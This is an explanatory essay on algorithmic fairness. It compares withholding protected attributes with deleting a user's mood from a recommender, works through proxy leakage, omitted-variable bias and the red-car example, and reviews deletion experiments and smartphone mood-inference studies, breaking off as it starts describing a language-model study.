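# Withholding a mood from a recommender compared with withholding a protected attribute

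## Withholding an attribute, and how a mood differs from a group label

Fairness through unawareness is the idea that an automated system treats people fairly if it is not given their protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that a decision must not depend on. For example, a bank following this rule deletes the race column from its loan records before training a model on them. The rule is easy to follow, but machine learning fairness researchers mostly consider it inadequate because the remaining columns usually contain much of the same information.

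A company can withhold a person's mood from a system, as well as a group label. A recommender system, the software that picks which videos, songs or products a person sees next, may receive a reading of that person's mood, and its owner may decide to remove that reading. The owner can then claim, as the bank does, that the system never receives the information. It is not obvious that the usual reply to the bank also works here, because a great many people share a race, more or less for life, while a mood belongs to one person and may last only an afternoon.

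### The rule and the standard objection

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the rule a formal definition, under which an algorithm is fair as long as its decision-making process makes no explicit use of any protected attribute. Let $A$ be the protected attributes, $X$ everything else on record about a person, and $Y$ the outcome to predict. Any function that computes its prediction from $X$ alone then meets the definition. The word "explicit" matters because the definition restricts only the list of inputs, not what the predictions end up depending on.

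The objection to withholding an attribute is that the remaining inputs can reveal it. Sometimes a single input is enough. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that an algorithm can often recover a person's gender from a name. Other inputs reveal the attribute only in combination. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, cite browsing history, where one visited page is weak evidence of the visitor's gender but a few hundred together can be strong evidence. An input that carries information about the withheld variable is called a proxy for it. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of a whole set of proxies by training a second model to predict the attribute from them. The model's score is, in effect, how often it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A score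 of one half is no better than chance, while a score of one means the proxies separate members from non-members perfectly, so deleting the attribute has hidden nothing.

Proxies do harm only if the model gives them weight, and training makes that likely. Training adjusts a model to minimise the error in its predictions of the recorded outcomes, so an input that lowers the error gains weight, whatever the reason. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank with twenty years of repayment data that don't include skin colour, in a country where postcode correlates with racial origin. If repayment also differed by racial origin in those years, a model that uses postcode predicts better than one that doesn't. The article also cites the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who point out that the criteria relevant to a sensible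 decision are sometimes also reliable proxies, so a bank that removes the proxies can also remove information it had good reason to use.

Put the two steps together and the conclusion follows. Deleting the field does not delete the dependence. A short identity from probability theory makes this exact:

$$E[Y \mid X=x] \;=\; \sum_a P(A=a \mid X=x)\; E[Y \mid X=x, A=a].$$

The left side is the best prediction (in the sense of least squared error) that a model can make from the remaining inputs. On the right, each term is the prediction the model would have made had it known the attribute, weighted by how probable that value of the attribute is given the remaining inputs. So the deleted field comes back as a guess. If $X$ pins down $A$, the sum collapses to one term and the deletion has changed nothing. If $X$ carries no information about $A$, everybody gets the same weights and the dependence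 really is gone. Most real cases lie somewhere between. (Dropping the attribute can even introduce an unfairness that was not there before, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example about red cars and insurance premiums.)

The identity holds for any withheld variable, moods included. That much of the objection needs no adjustment.

### An app that drops its mood field

An invented app sells clothes and gadgets and shows short videos in between. For two years, it asked users who opened it to rate their mood on a slider from 0 (awful) to 100 (wonderful). It stored the answer in a field called "mood" and passed the field to the model that ranks videos and products. The model learned from these records that people who set the slider low watch for longer late at night and buy more on impulse, and it ranked what they saw accordingly. After users complained, the company removed the slider, deleted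 the field and retrained the model. The model still receives the time of day, scrolling speed, searches, time spent on each video, and past purchases. The company now tells users that their mood plays no part in what they see.

The objection applies here too, since slow scrolling at two in the morning may be a proxy for mood, as a postcode is for race. But *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) discusses a stricter definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if its power to predict the outcome comes entirely from its association with the group. Scrolling speed might qualify, if slow scrollers buy more only because people in a low mood scroll slowly. Purchase history would not, because somebody who bought running shoes last month may want socks in any mood. The company could easily give up scrolling speed, but it could hardly run a shop without purchase history.

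*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) separates deliberate omission, where a developer has the attribute and keeps it from the model, from cases where the attribute is missing. The app began by deliberately withholding users' moods from the recommender. Now that the slider is gone, nobody records the moods, so they are missing as well, and even the company can't check whether users in a low mood still get a different feed.

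### Usual level and fluctuation

The slider combined several things that psychologists keep apart into one number. An emotion is a reaction to something in particular. *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions* gives the example of a young man who is proud of having saved a child from drowning. A mood is more diffuse. On the classic accounts that *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* summarises, it lasts longer than an emotion and has no single clear cause. It may go on for hours or days. According to *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, a run of mildly pleasant events can add up to a good mood, which is relevant to the design of short-video feeds.

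Duration does not reliably separate moods from emotions. *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood*, a short review, relies on work by Beedie and colleagues that gathered the distinctions academics and non-academics draw. Their answers described emotions as both shorter and longer than moods, so the review instead uses criteria such as whether the feeling is directed at something and whether the person can identify its cause. A recommender seldom has access to either. Irritation at a late parcel and general grumpiness may produce the same scrolling, so for most purposes "mood" can include both and mean any emotional state that lasts between minutes and days.

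A trait is something else again, a lasting disposition such as a tendency to worry or a sunny temperament. It shows in the average of a person's moods over many months. This suggests splitting each mood in two. For person $i$ at time $t$,

$$M_{it} = \mu_i + m_{it}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the person's long-run average, and $m_{it}$ is the fluctuation around that average at time $t$. Each person's fluctuations average out to zero.

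Suppose one user of the app averages 70 on the mood slider and another averages 45, and both set it to 50 on a Tuesday evening. The first user is 20 points below her average and having a bad day, while the second is 5 points above his and having a fairly good one. A model that responds to departures from each user's average, rather than to the raw number, treats these identical entries as opposites.

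A user's usual mood level behaves much like a group label. It is the same at every visit, and it sorts users into the generally gloomy and the generally cheerful. Evidence about it also accumulates across visits. Suppose, for illustration, that mood fluctuates around the usual level with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that each visit gives the app one rough reading of the mood, with an error whose standard deviation is 20. A single reading then typically differs from the usual level by about $\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 25$ points, but the average of a hundred well-spaced readings differs by only about 2.5. After a year of ordinary use, the app can therefore recover the user's usual level even though the mood field was deleted.

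None of this holds for the fluctuation, which is tonight's departure from the usual level. Even an app that knows the usual level perfectly has only one reading of the fluctuation, with an error of 20 points when the fluctuation itself is typically 15. A longer history improves the estimate of the usual level but does almost nothing to improve the estimate of the fluctuation, unless some earlier visits were close enough in time to share tonight's mood. The same inputs can therefore reveal the usual level and the fluctuation to very different degrees, so "the app can infer your mood" is ambiguous without specifying which one is meant.

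The split between a person's usual mood and fluctuations from it depends on the period used for the average, which the formula doesn't specify. If someone has been miserable for three months, their usual level is low when the average covers a season, but those months count as a long fluctuation when it covers five years.

### Five assumptions about a fixed attribute

The literature on unawareness developed around race and sex, and its arguments rely on assumptions that often go unstated because they fit those attributes naturally.

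1. *The value is constant.* In the definition of Kusner and colleagues, $A$ carries no date. Each person has one value of it, and last year's records bear on that value as well as today's do. A usual level roughly satisfies this. A fluctuation does not: an app that works out a low mood from last month's purchases has worked out last month's mood.

2. *Somebody knows the value.* To test a system for bias, an auditor ordinarily needs to know who belongs to which group. Wang, Yin and colleagues call this the complete demographic assumption and give plenty of reasons why it fails in practice. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, for instance, and only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Still, a job applicant who leaves a box blank generally knows what belongs in it, and could fill it in next year. The user who was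 low at nine o'clock on Tuesday can offer next year, at best, a recollection.

3. *People fall into groups by it.* Demographic parity, one of the common tests, compares the rate of favourable decisions in one group with the rate in another. The app's "low" group on Tuesday evening is a different set of people by Wednesday, and over a year nearly every user belongs to it at some point. What has a mood is a person-moment, one person at one time. Comparing all the low person-moments with all the high ones mixes two contrasts, gloomy people against cheerful people and people's bad days against their own good days.

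4. *The system does not cause it.* Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, draw the protected attribute as a root node in their causal diagram, which means that nothing else in the diagram influences it. They describe this as the common assumption, though a debated one. It suits a bank well enough, since refusing a loan may damage a credit score and leaves the applicant's race where it was. Mood sits in the middle of the diagram. *Mood and Emotions among Inmates after COVID-19 Pandemic* characterises a person's mood as both a consequence of recent actions and a determinant of later behaviour. Ten minutes of the app's videos are among the causes of the mood in which a user meets the eleventh.

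5. *Responding to it is suspect.* Kusner and colleagues take the decision about which attributes to protect "as a primitive", so their definitions begin after somebody has made that decision. For race in lending, there are laws and a long history to make it with. For moods, no such verdict is to hand. A person who notices that a friend is low and speaks more gently is responding to a mood, and most people would think less of a friend who did not. The app could hold back gambling advertisements on a user's bad nights, or it could save them for exactly those nights. Unawareness rules out both.

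The identity for $E[Y \mid X=x]$ uses none of these five assumptions. It needs only that the remaining inputs carry some information about the withheld variable and that the variable still helps predict the outcome once those inputs are known. The assumptions become relevant when someone wants to use old records to estimate how much information leaks, demonstrate the leak to an outsider, predict what happens after the system has run for a year, or call the result an injustice. A company could therefore lose the argument about whether its app still responds to mood and still have much to dispute about what follows from that.

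### How fixed the fixed attributes are

Moods change, but protected attributes can change too. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that fair machine learning has treated race, gender, age and disability as interchangeable, and lists fluidity among the ways they differ. Age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and race usually stays the same over a person's life but depends on context, including who is doing the classifying. The US census used the category "Mulatto" from 1850 until 1920, and in 1997 "Asian Pacific Islander" became two categories, so a person's recorded race could change without any action on their part. Wang concludes that, depending on the attribute, researchers may have to collect labels again as time and context change.

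Other work makes the same point from the perspective of the people being labelled. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) draws on the view that race is more a process of interaction than something a person has, and recommends that projects holding demographic data for a long time at least let people update their entries. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), an audit of recorded speech collections, finds problems with sorting people into separate categories as well as with assuming that their labels stay constant. Speakers who could describe themselves in their own words combined trans, non-binary and masculine identities that mutually exclusive options would have forced them to choose between.

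Formal work still treats protected attributes as constant, largely for convenience, and some researchers acknowledge this. Rateike and colleagues model a bank that lends over many rounds, where each decision changes an applicant's credit score and so affects the next decision. The score has a time subscript, but the protected attribute initially has none because they assume it is immutable. In an appendix, they explain that they make this assumption for simplicity, and they call it controversial because social categories have unstable boundaries and people can correct an identity that others assigned to them at birth. Their example is a person who has one religion at birth and another later in life.

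*Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) argues that a model can treat even age as independent of time, because everybody ages at the same rate and the order of people from youngest to oldest never changes. By this reasoning, a changing attribute must keep people in the same order to count as fixed for modelling purposes. People's usual levels of mood might meet this condition, at least over a year or two, but fluctuations in mood don't, because they reorder the app's users several times a day.

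Moods also change much faster than group labels. If the app had asked for gender at sign-up, the answer would still be right for most users years later, while a mood entered at breakfast may be out of date by lunch. A changed entry also means something different. When somebody corrects a record of their gender or religion, the old entry may have been wrong all along, and the person has the authority to say so. When a user sets the mood slider to 30 on Tuesday and 65 on Wednesday, both entries were correct when they were made.

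Formal work can accommodate attributes that change over time. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that group membership is constant, and attaches a time to each instance of it. A job applicant may be older when she applies again, and a bank customer on holiday makes a payment from a different continent. The same notation works for moods, such as "low at nine on Tuesday". But the job application includes a birth date and the payment record includes the continent, whereas an app without the mood slider has no mood entry to attach a time to.

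## What a model does when the attribute is removed

When the app deleted its mood field, it also retrained the model that ranks videos and products. Retraining without an input changes the weights on the others, because inputs that correlate with the missing one take on part of its weight. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

### Where the weight goes

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, invents a society in which employers set monthly salaries by a fixed rule. Everybody gets a base of 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, and immigrants get 500 less. Her data set has ten people. The five immigrants average 4 years of education and the five natives average 6.6. A linear model fitted to education and ethnicity recovers the rule exactly. If the data scientist leaves ethnicity out, the best-fitting line is

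$$\text{salary} = 602 + 128 \times \text{education}.$$

A year of education now seems to be worth 128 instead of 100. The extra 28 has nothing to do with what employers pay for schooling. Immigrants in these data tend to have less education, so a short education is weak evidence that somebody is an immigrant, and the steeper line marks the salary down for it. In general, if the omitted variable $s$ has coefficient $\beta$ in the true rule, the coefficient on the remaining variable $x$ shifts by

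$$\Delta = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

Collecting more data does not shrink this shift. It disappears only if the omitted variable has no effect or is uncorrelated with $x$.

The new line puts the average immigrant's pay 333 below the average native's. Of that gap, 260 is the difference in education at the true rate of 100 a year. The other 73 is the part of the ethnic penalty that the line still applies through education, about 15% of the original 500. Žliobaitė concludes that omitting the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination, which seems too strong for her own example. Omitting it reduced the average gap from 760 in actual pay to 333, although that is still more than education justifies.

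The penalty also falls on different people. A native with one year of education earned 1,100 under the old rule, and the new line recommends 730. An immigrant with ten years earned 1,500, and the line recommends 1,882. The line now lowers the recommended salary of people who resemble the average immigrant, whether or not they are immigrants. In the app, someone who scrolls slowly at two in the morning because she works nights may get the low-mood feed even when she is in a good mood.

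*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes work that tests for proxies using omitted-variable bias. The test fits the model with and without the attribute and compares the weights on the suspect input. One of the paper's examples is a Facebook group whose members file more insurance claims. Membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that also had the applicants' genetic predisposition to cancer, so it was a proxy for the predisposition. The app could have run the same test on scrolling speed during the two years when it had the slider. The test fails when two inputs carry the same information, because whichever one the auditor starts with looks like a proxy for the other.

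### The leakage share

The 15% in the salary example follows from a general formula. Let $M$ be the user's mood, $X$ the remaining inputs and $Y$ the outcome, here purchases, and suppose

$$Y = bM + cX + e,$$

where $e$ is noise unrelated to the other two. The slope $b$ is how strongly purchases respond to mood when the other inputs stay the same. A model that receives mood learns both $b$ and $c$. For a model that doesn't, the best prediction is

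$$E[Y \mid X] = cX + b\,E[M \mid X].$$

The term $cX$ was there before the deletion. The other term is the original mood term with a guess in place of the mood. The effect of the deletion therefore depends on how closely the guess follows the real mood.

Suppose all the variables are jointly normal, which means that they follow bell curves and that the best guess of one from the others is always a straight-line formula. Take everybody whose true mood is $m$ and average the guesses about them. As $m$ rises, this average rises with slope

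$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(E[M \mid X],\,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[M \mid X])}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} \;=\; R^2.$$

The first equality holds because the error in a best guess is uncorrelated with the guess, so the guess's covariance with the true mood equals its own variance. The last equality is the definition of $R^2$, the share of the variance in mood that the proxies explain. Deleting mood changes the mood term's slope from $b$ to $bR^2$ on average. The leakage share, the part of the model's original response to mood that remains through proxies, is therefore $R^2$.

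The salary example fits this. Education explains 14.6% of the variance in ethnicity among Žliobaitė's ten people, and 14.6% of 500 is 73. (Ethnicity there is a 0 or a 1, which is nothing like a bell curve. The formula holds for any least-squares linear model. Normality adds that no curved model could predict better and that the average response is a straight line.)

Suppose the app's original model predicted €2 more of impulse spending for every ten-point drop in a user's mood. For the same drop, the retrained model still adds €1.80 on average if the $R^2$ is 0.9, and €0.20 if it is 0.1.

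The leakage share can be very different for a user's usual mood level and for tonight's fluctuation around it. In the earlier illustration, fluctuations are 15 points and the error per visit is 20, so $R^2$ for tonight's fluctuation is $15^2/(15^2+20^2) = 0.36$ if the app already knows the user's usual level. After a hundred visits, the error in the usual level is only about 2.5 points. If usual levels vary between users with a standard deviation of 15, $R^2$ for the usual level is $15^2/(15^2+2.5^2)$, or about 0.97. With these invented numbers, deleting the mood field would remove almost two thirds of the model's response to a bad evening but hardly any of its response to a usually low mood.

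A leak occurs only if both $b$ and $R^2$ are above zero. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) includes a similar pair of conditions in its definition of proxy use. A component of a model counts as a proxy only if it correlates closely with the protected attribute and causally influences the model's output.

### The red car

In the salary example, the omitted attribute affected the outcome, and deleting it removed part of an existing penalty. Deletion can also create a penalty where there was none. Kusner and colleagues show this with a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anybody else and have no more accidents. The insurer can observe race $A$ and a driver's preference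 for red cars $X$, but not aggression $U$:

$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U.$$

An insurer following fairness through unawareness predicts accidents $Y$ from car colour alone. Owners of red cars really do have more accidents on average, so colour gets a positive weight (taking all three coefficients as positive),

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)}.$$

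Drivers of that race then pay more on average because more of them own red cars, even though they drive no more dangerously than others.

If the insurer adds race to the model, the regression gives colour the weight $\gamma/\beta$ and race the weight $-\alpha\gamma/\beta$. Substituting the equation for $X$ leaves a prediction of $\gamma U$, which depends only on aggression. The negative weight on race subtracts the part of a driver's taste for red that race accounts for, and the remainder is evidence of aggression. The price therefore no longer varies with race, as it did when the model left race out.

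The same thing can happen with moods. Suppose the app's users browse late at night for two unrelated reasons: they are in high spirits ($M$), or they are looking for something to buy ($U$). Late-night browsing is $X = M + U$ and purchases are $Y = U$, with $M$ and $U$ independent and each of variance 1. Mood has no effect on purchases. Without the mood field, browsing gets the weight

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{1}{2},$$

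so the score is $\tfrac12 M + \tfrac12 U$, and it rises by 0.5 for each unit of mood. With the mood field, the fitted score is $X - M = U$, and mood has no effect on it. After the deletion, a cheerful user who wants nothing sees more products than she should, and a gloomy user who needs a winter coat sees fewer.

The leakage formula covers this case too. In the full model, browsing has weight 1 and mood has weight $-1$. A unit of mood adds 1 to the score through browsing, and the mood term subtracts it again. Browsing explains half the variance in mood, so deleting mood leaves only half of that correction, and a unit of mood still adds $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ to the score. The harm here comes from the part of the correction that is lost, whereas in the salary example it came from the part of the penalty that leaked back.

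A low $R^2$ therefore does not always benefit users. Suppose the variance of $U$ is 9 instead of 1. Browsing then explains only 10% of the variance in mood, so a hidden penalty would mostly have disappeared. But the score in the late-night example now rises by 0.9 per unit of mood. The list of inputs does not show which case applies, because that depends on how mood affects browsing and purchases.

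The choice of remedy also depends on it. Žliobaitė recommends training with the attribute and then replacing its term with a constant, such as its coefficient times its average value. In the salary example this gives $1000 + 100 \times \text{education} - 250$ for everybody, which removes the ethnic penalty. She reports that lawyers still favour removing the attribute outright. The app could have done the same as Žliobaitė by keeping its old model and entering 50 as everybody's mood. Without retraining, the proxies would have gained no weight. But in the late-night example, this remedy leaves a score of $X$ plus a constant. That score rises by a full point per unit of mood, twice as much as it does after plain deletion. To keep mood out of the score, the app would have to continue asking users how they feel.

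Including the attribute doesn't always solve the problem either. Kusner and colleagues' next example is a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhood correlates with race because housing is segregated, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. A model given both race and neighbourhood still makes predictions that depend on race, because here the neighbourhood itself raises the number of arrests.

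### Experiments that delete an attribute

In 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit over discrimination in housing advertisements and agreed to change a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser gives the tool a list of people, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. Facebook built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. This version does not use age, gender, postcode or several other profile fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions. They made lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, varied the share of men, gave each list to both tools and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who received the advertisement through the original tool and 91.2% through the version without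 gender. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% through the original tool and over 95% through the version without gender.

Switching from an all-male to an all-female list thus raised the share of women by about 95 percentage points with the original tool and by about 86 with the modified one, so roughly nine tenths of the response to gender remained. This fraction is not $R^2$ itself, because the original tool also used online behaviour, and that part of the response never depended on the gender field. The measurements also reflect Facebook's delivery system, which determines who in an audience sees an advertisement and can add its own skew. But it handled both audiences, so it can't easily explain why the two results are so close.

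Results from public services are more mixed. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, deleted a protected attribute in four settings. Each model picked a limited number of cases for help or inspection. They measured fairness by comparing groups on recall, the share of cases in real need that the model picked, and measured accuracy as the share of picked cases that were in real need. Before any intervention, recall differed between groups by 30% to 100%.

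| Setting | What the model predicted | Attribute removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within 12 months | Race | Somewhat less fair on average |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | Median income | No effect on fairness or accuracy |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Student not returning next year | Age relative to grade | Somewhat fairer, with a moderate loss of accuracy |
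| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded within four months | Poverty level | Somewhat fairer |

The disparity remained in both settings that improved. The algebra allows all of these outcomes. The San Jose model kept house prices and census data, from which it could probably reconstruct median income almost completely, and deletion changes nothing when the leakage share is near 1. In Kansas, the model may have been using race to make a correction, as in the red car example. Lamba and colleagues note that a model with access to the attribute can find patterns that improve its accuracy for the protected group, but they don't establish that this happened in Kansas. The only methods that removed the disparities in all four settings set a separate cut-off score for each group, which requires knowing each person's group.

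Ceccon and colleagues come closest to testing $b$ and $R^2$ separately. Their classifiers never received the protected attribute. To create a penalty of known size, they changed a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative in the training data, but not in the test data. In a collection of chest X-rays, a second model could tell women from men almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998 where 0.5 is chance. Changing all the women's positive training labels to negative raised the gap in recall between the sexes from 0.01 to 0.48. In an employment data set where the proxies for ethnicity scored only 0.68, the same treatment raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.09, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

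The corrupted labels still did harm when the proxies were weak. In the employment data, recall also fell for the advantaged group, so the damage spread across both groups instead of falling on one. The natives with little education in Žliobaitė's example were harmed in the same way.

Evidence from recommenders is more limited. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers users' attributes from the lists a recommender shows them. On MovieLens-1m, a data set of film ratings, the best accuracy was 76% for gender, 47% for seven age groups and 21% for 21 occupations. On a music data set, gender accuracy was 65%. The lists evidently carry some information about age and occupation, but the gender figures are hard to interpret without the share of men among the users, since always guessing "man" does well when most users are men. The experiment also doesn't compare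 a recommender before and after an attribute is removed.

*FairJob* (2024) is a data set of clicks on job advertisements for measuring how much click predictions differ between men and women. The advertising company that produced it has no record of users' gender, so it builds a substitute from whether a user mostly interacts with products for women or for men, and it keeps that substitute out of its prediction engine. Researchers can therefore check a model's predictions against a variable the model never received. But nobody can verify how well the substitute matches users' actual gender, so any measured gap is uncertain too.

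### Deleting the proxies as well

A company can reduce the leak further by also deleting inputs that correlate with the attribute. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the most strongly correlated inputs one at a time, the corrupted labels did less and less damage to fairness. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, points out that this loses predictive information, as it did for the bank. The late-night example is an extreme case. Browsing is the only proxy for mood, so deleting it makes the score independent of mood. But browsing is also the only evidence of what anybody wants to buy, so without it the app would show everyone the same products.

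Like the identity in the previous section, the leakage formula holds for any withheld variable, so it applies to moods even though they are fleeting. The app's owner can still reasonably dispute the size of $R^2$. Gender leaves traces across years of online behaviour, and sex is visible in a chest X-ray, so the high figures from Facebook and the X-ray collection are no guide to how much of a low mood on Tuesday evening shows up in that evening's scrolling. Estimating that requires measurements of moods.

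## How well, and for how long, behaviour reveals a mood

The leakage share for a mood is $R^2$, the share of the variance in mood that the remaining inputs explain. A company could estimate the leakage share for gender once and rely on it for years, but an estimate for mood must specify a time, because scrolling that reveals a low mood at nine o'clock may reveal almost nothing about the same person's mood at midnight.

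### What the app still records

The app still records when a user opens it, which videos she skips and how soon, how long she stays with the others (the dwell time), what she types and how fast, and the content of everything she watches or buys. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on recommenders that respond to feelings, and describes the mood-aware ones as inferring moods from behaviour, context and past interactions. The app therefore keeps much the same data that an engineer would use to build a mood detector.

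The closest measurements of how well behaviour reveals a mood come from phone studies. Volunteers install a program that logs how they use their phone and prompts them many times a day to report how they feel. Researchers then train a model to predict these reports from the log. The log includes some of the inputs a recommender app has, such as the time of day and touches on the screen, but not which videos somebody skipped. It also includes steps, location and nearby Wi-Fi networks, which a shopping app may not have.

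### Eight countries and 678 phones

Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, collected 329,974 mood reports from 678 university students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. For four weeks in the autumn of 2020, an app prompted the students about 20 times a day to pick one of five faces, from very negative to very positive. It also logged touches, screen time, notifications, movement, wireless signals and time spent in each category of app. The researchers summarised the five minutes before each report and the five minutes after it in 105 numbers, then trained models to separate negative reports from neutral and positive ones.

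Most signals were weak on their own, and the useful ones differed between countries. Heavy use of news apps was associated with negative moods in Italy, as was light use of music apps in China and Mongolia. In Denmark, time spent cycling was associated with positive moods. But in most of the countries, negative reports became more common from morning to night. Every recommender has access to the time of day, so this proxy remains whatever else the company deletes.

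The models' scores measure how well they rank negative moments above other ones. The scale is the same as for the gender proxies, where one half is chance. The researchers tested the models on new users, whose reports were not in the training data, and on users who had contributed half of their reports to it. They call the models in the second test partially personalised.

| Test | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
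|---|---|---|---|
| New users, same country as the training data | 0.51 | 0.41 (Denmark) | 0.62 (Mexico) |
| New users, different country | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Partially personalised, same country | 0.85 | 0.78 (China) | 0.98 (Mexico) |
| Partially personalised, different country | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

For new users, the models did no better than guessing, even in the country that supplied the training data. Training on seven countries and testing on the eighth did not help either, with scores between 0.41 and 0.56. Personalisation made a very large difference, and more so within a country than across borders. (The Mexican extremes come from only 20 people. Meegahapola and colleagues also point out that the students moved around less during the pandemic, which may have made location less informative than usual.)

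On these figures, a mood is far harder to detect than a group label when the model has no data on the person. The score for detecting sex was 0.998 on the chest X-rays that Ceccon and colleagues used, and even the weak proxies for ethnicity in their employment data gave a score of 0.68. The personalised score of 0.85 for mood looks much closer to the scores for group labels, but it may not measure the same thing.

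### Recognising the person or the moment

A personalised model can improve by learning how a particular user behaves when she is low, or by learning that she is low more often than other people. The second captures her usual level, but does not help the model distinguish a bad night from her other nights.

Much of the variation in mood reports comes from differences in people's usual moods. In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) asked 90 Americans over 50 to rate their feelings six times a day for a week. Stable differences between people accounted for 63% of the variance in happiness and 54% of the variance in dejection.

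To see what score this could produce, suppose that moods and a model's predictions are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and that a report counts as low if it falls below the median. The probability that the model ranks a random low moment and a random high moment correctly is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A model given only each person's usual level of dejection would have $\rho^2 = 0.54$ and a score of 0.85, which is also the average personalised score in the eight countries. The match proves little, because the students were younger and far fewer than half of their reports were negative. But the calculation shows that a model could reach 0.85 without detecting any momentary change in mood.

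The way Meegahapola and colleagues divided the data raises another doubt. They describe balancing each user's training and test reports by mood but mention no ordering in time. Prompts came every 30 to 60 minutes, so a test report from 9:00 could fall between training reports from 8:30 and 9:30. Wi-Fi signals, which were among the most useful inputs in every country, could help a model match moments from the same evening. A recommender has no access to later reports when it ranks tonight's videos.

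In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a test that largely avoids both problems. Their data come from 282 students at a Korean university, who wore Fitbits and sent in 53,139 reports during three waves of about four weeks each, from 2020 to 2022. For each student, they trained models on the first 60% of the reports, tuned them on the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%. They used only sensor data recorded up to the moment of each prompt. They also classed each report as high or low relative to the median of the same student's training reports, so identifying which students were generally gloomy did little to improve a model's predictions.

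The best model scored 0.60 for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels. Stress was slightly easier to predict, at 0.63. In the last wave, where students also rated particular feelings, the scores were 0.67 for anger and 0.55 for feeling depressed. Scores for valence fell to about 0.58 for new students in the same wave and 0.54 for students in another year's wave, which also used different devices and procedures.

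The formula can convert these scores into approximate values of $R^2$ because Zhang and colleagues split the reports at the median. A score of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of 0.22 and an $R^2$ of about 5%. For anger, $R^2$ is about 14%. If the app's inputs were as informative as the data from these phones, deletion would reduce the extra €2 of predicted impulse spending on a bad evening to about €0.10. By comparison, Facebook's modified advertising tool kept about nine tenths of its response to gender.

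The 5% figure may be too low for the app. Self-reports are imperfect records of moods, so even a perfect detector would not match them completely. The app also has data on what people watch and search for, which these phones did not log, and a better model might extract more from the same signals. But Zhang and colleagues compared nine kinds of model and reported the best test score for each feeling, which probably inflated the results a little.

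High accuracy can also mislead when one mood dominates the reports. *Inferring Mood-While-Eating with Smartphone Sensing and Community-Based Model Personalization* (Bangamuarachchi, Chamantha and colleagues, 2023) studied the reports that students in the eight countries made during meals. The model classified 82.4% of new users' reports correctly as positive, neutral or negative. But 83% of the reports were positive and only 2.2% were negative, so a program that always answered "positive" would have done slightly better.

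The same researchers also had data from 84 students in Mexico, whose reports were more varied, with 52% positive. The model for new users was right only 24% of the time. Adding some of the user's own reports raised its accuracy to about 55%, and a method that also selected other people who behave similarly reached 64%. An app that had kept its old slider records could use this method for someone who joined after the slider was removed.

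Bangamuarachchi and colleagues also found that a general mood model did worse during meals than overall. One likely reason is that moods vary with activities, so a model that detects whether someone is working or resting can partly infer their mood from that. It can't do this when every report comes from the same activity. The app's users are all doing much the same thing when it ranks their videos, so results from whole days may overstate how well it can detect their moods. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) still describes small and uniform samples as an obstacle to models that work for new users.

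### Language models with access to the log

A language model can combine scattered evidence in ways a fixed list of 105 numbers can't. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model eight tools for searching the phone data of 50 cancer survivors. The model could choose which sensors and hours to examine, compare a day with the person's own baseline, and retrieve past cases with known outcomes. For moments from a set of 4,112 diary entries, it had to predict whether the person wanted to change how they were feeling.

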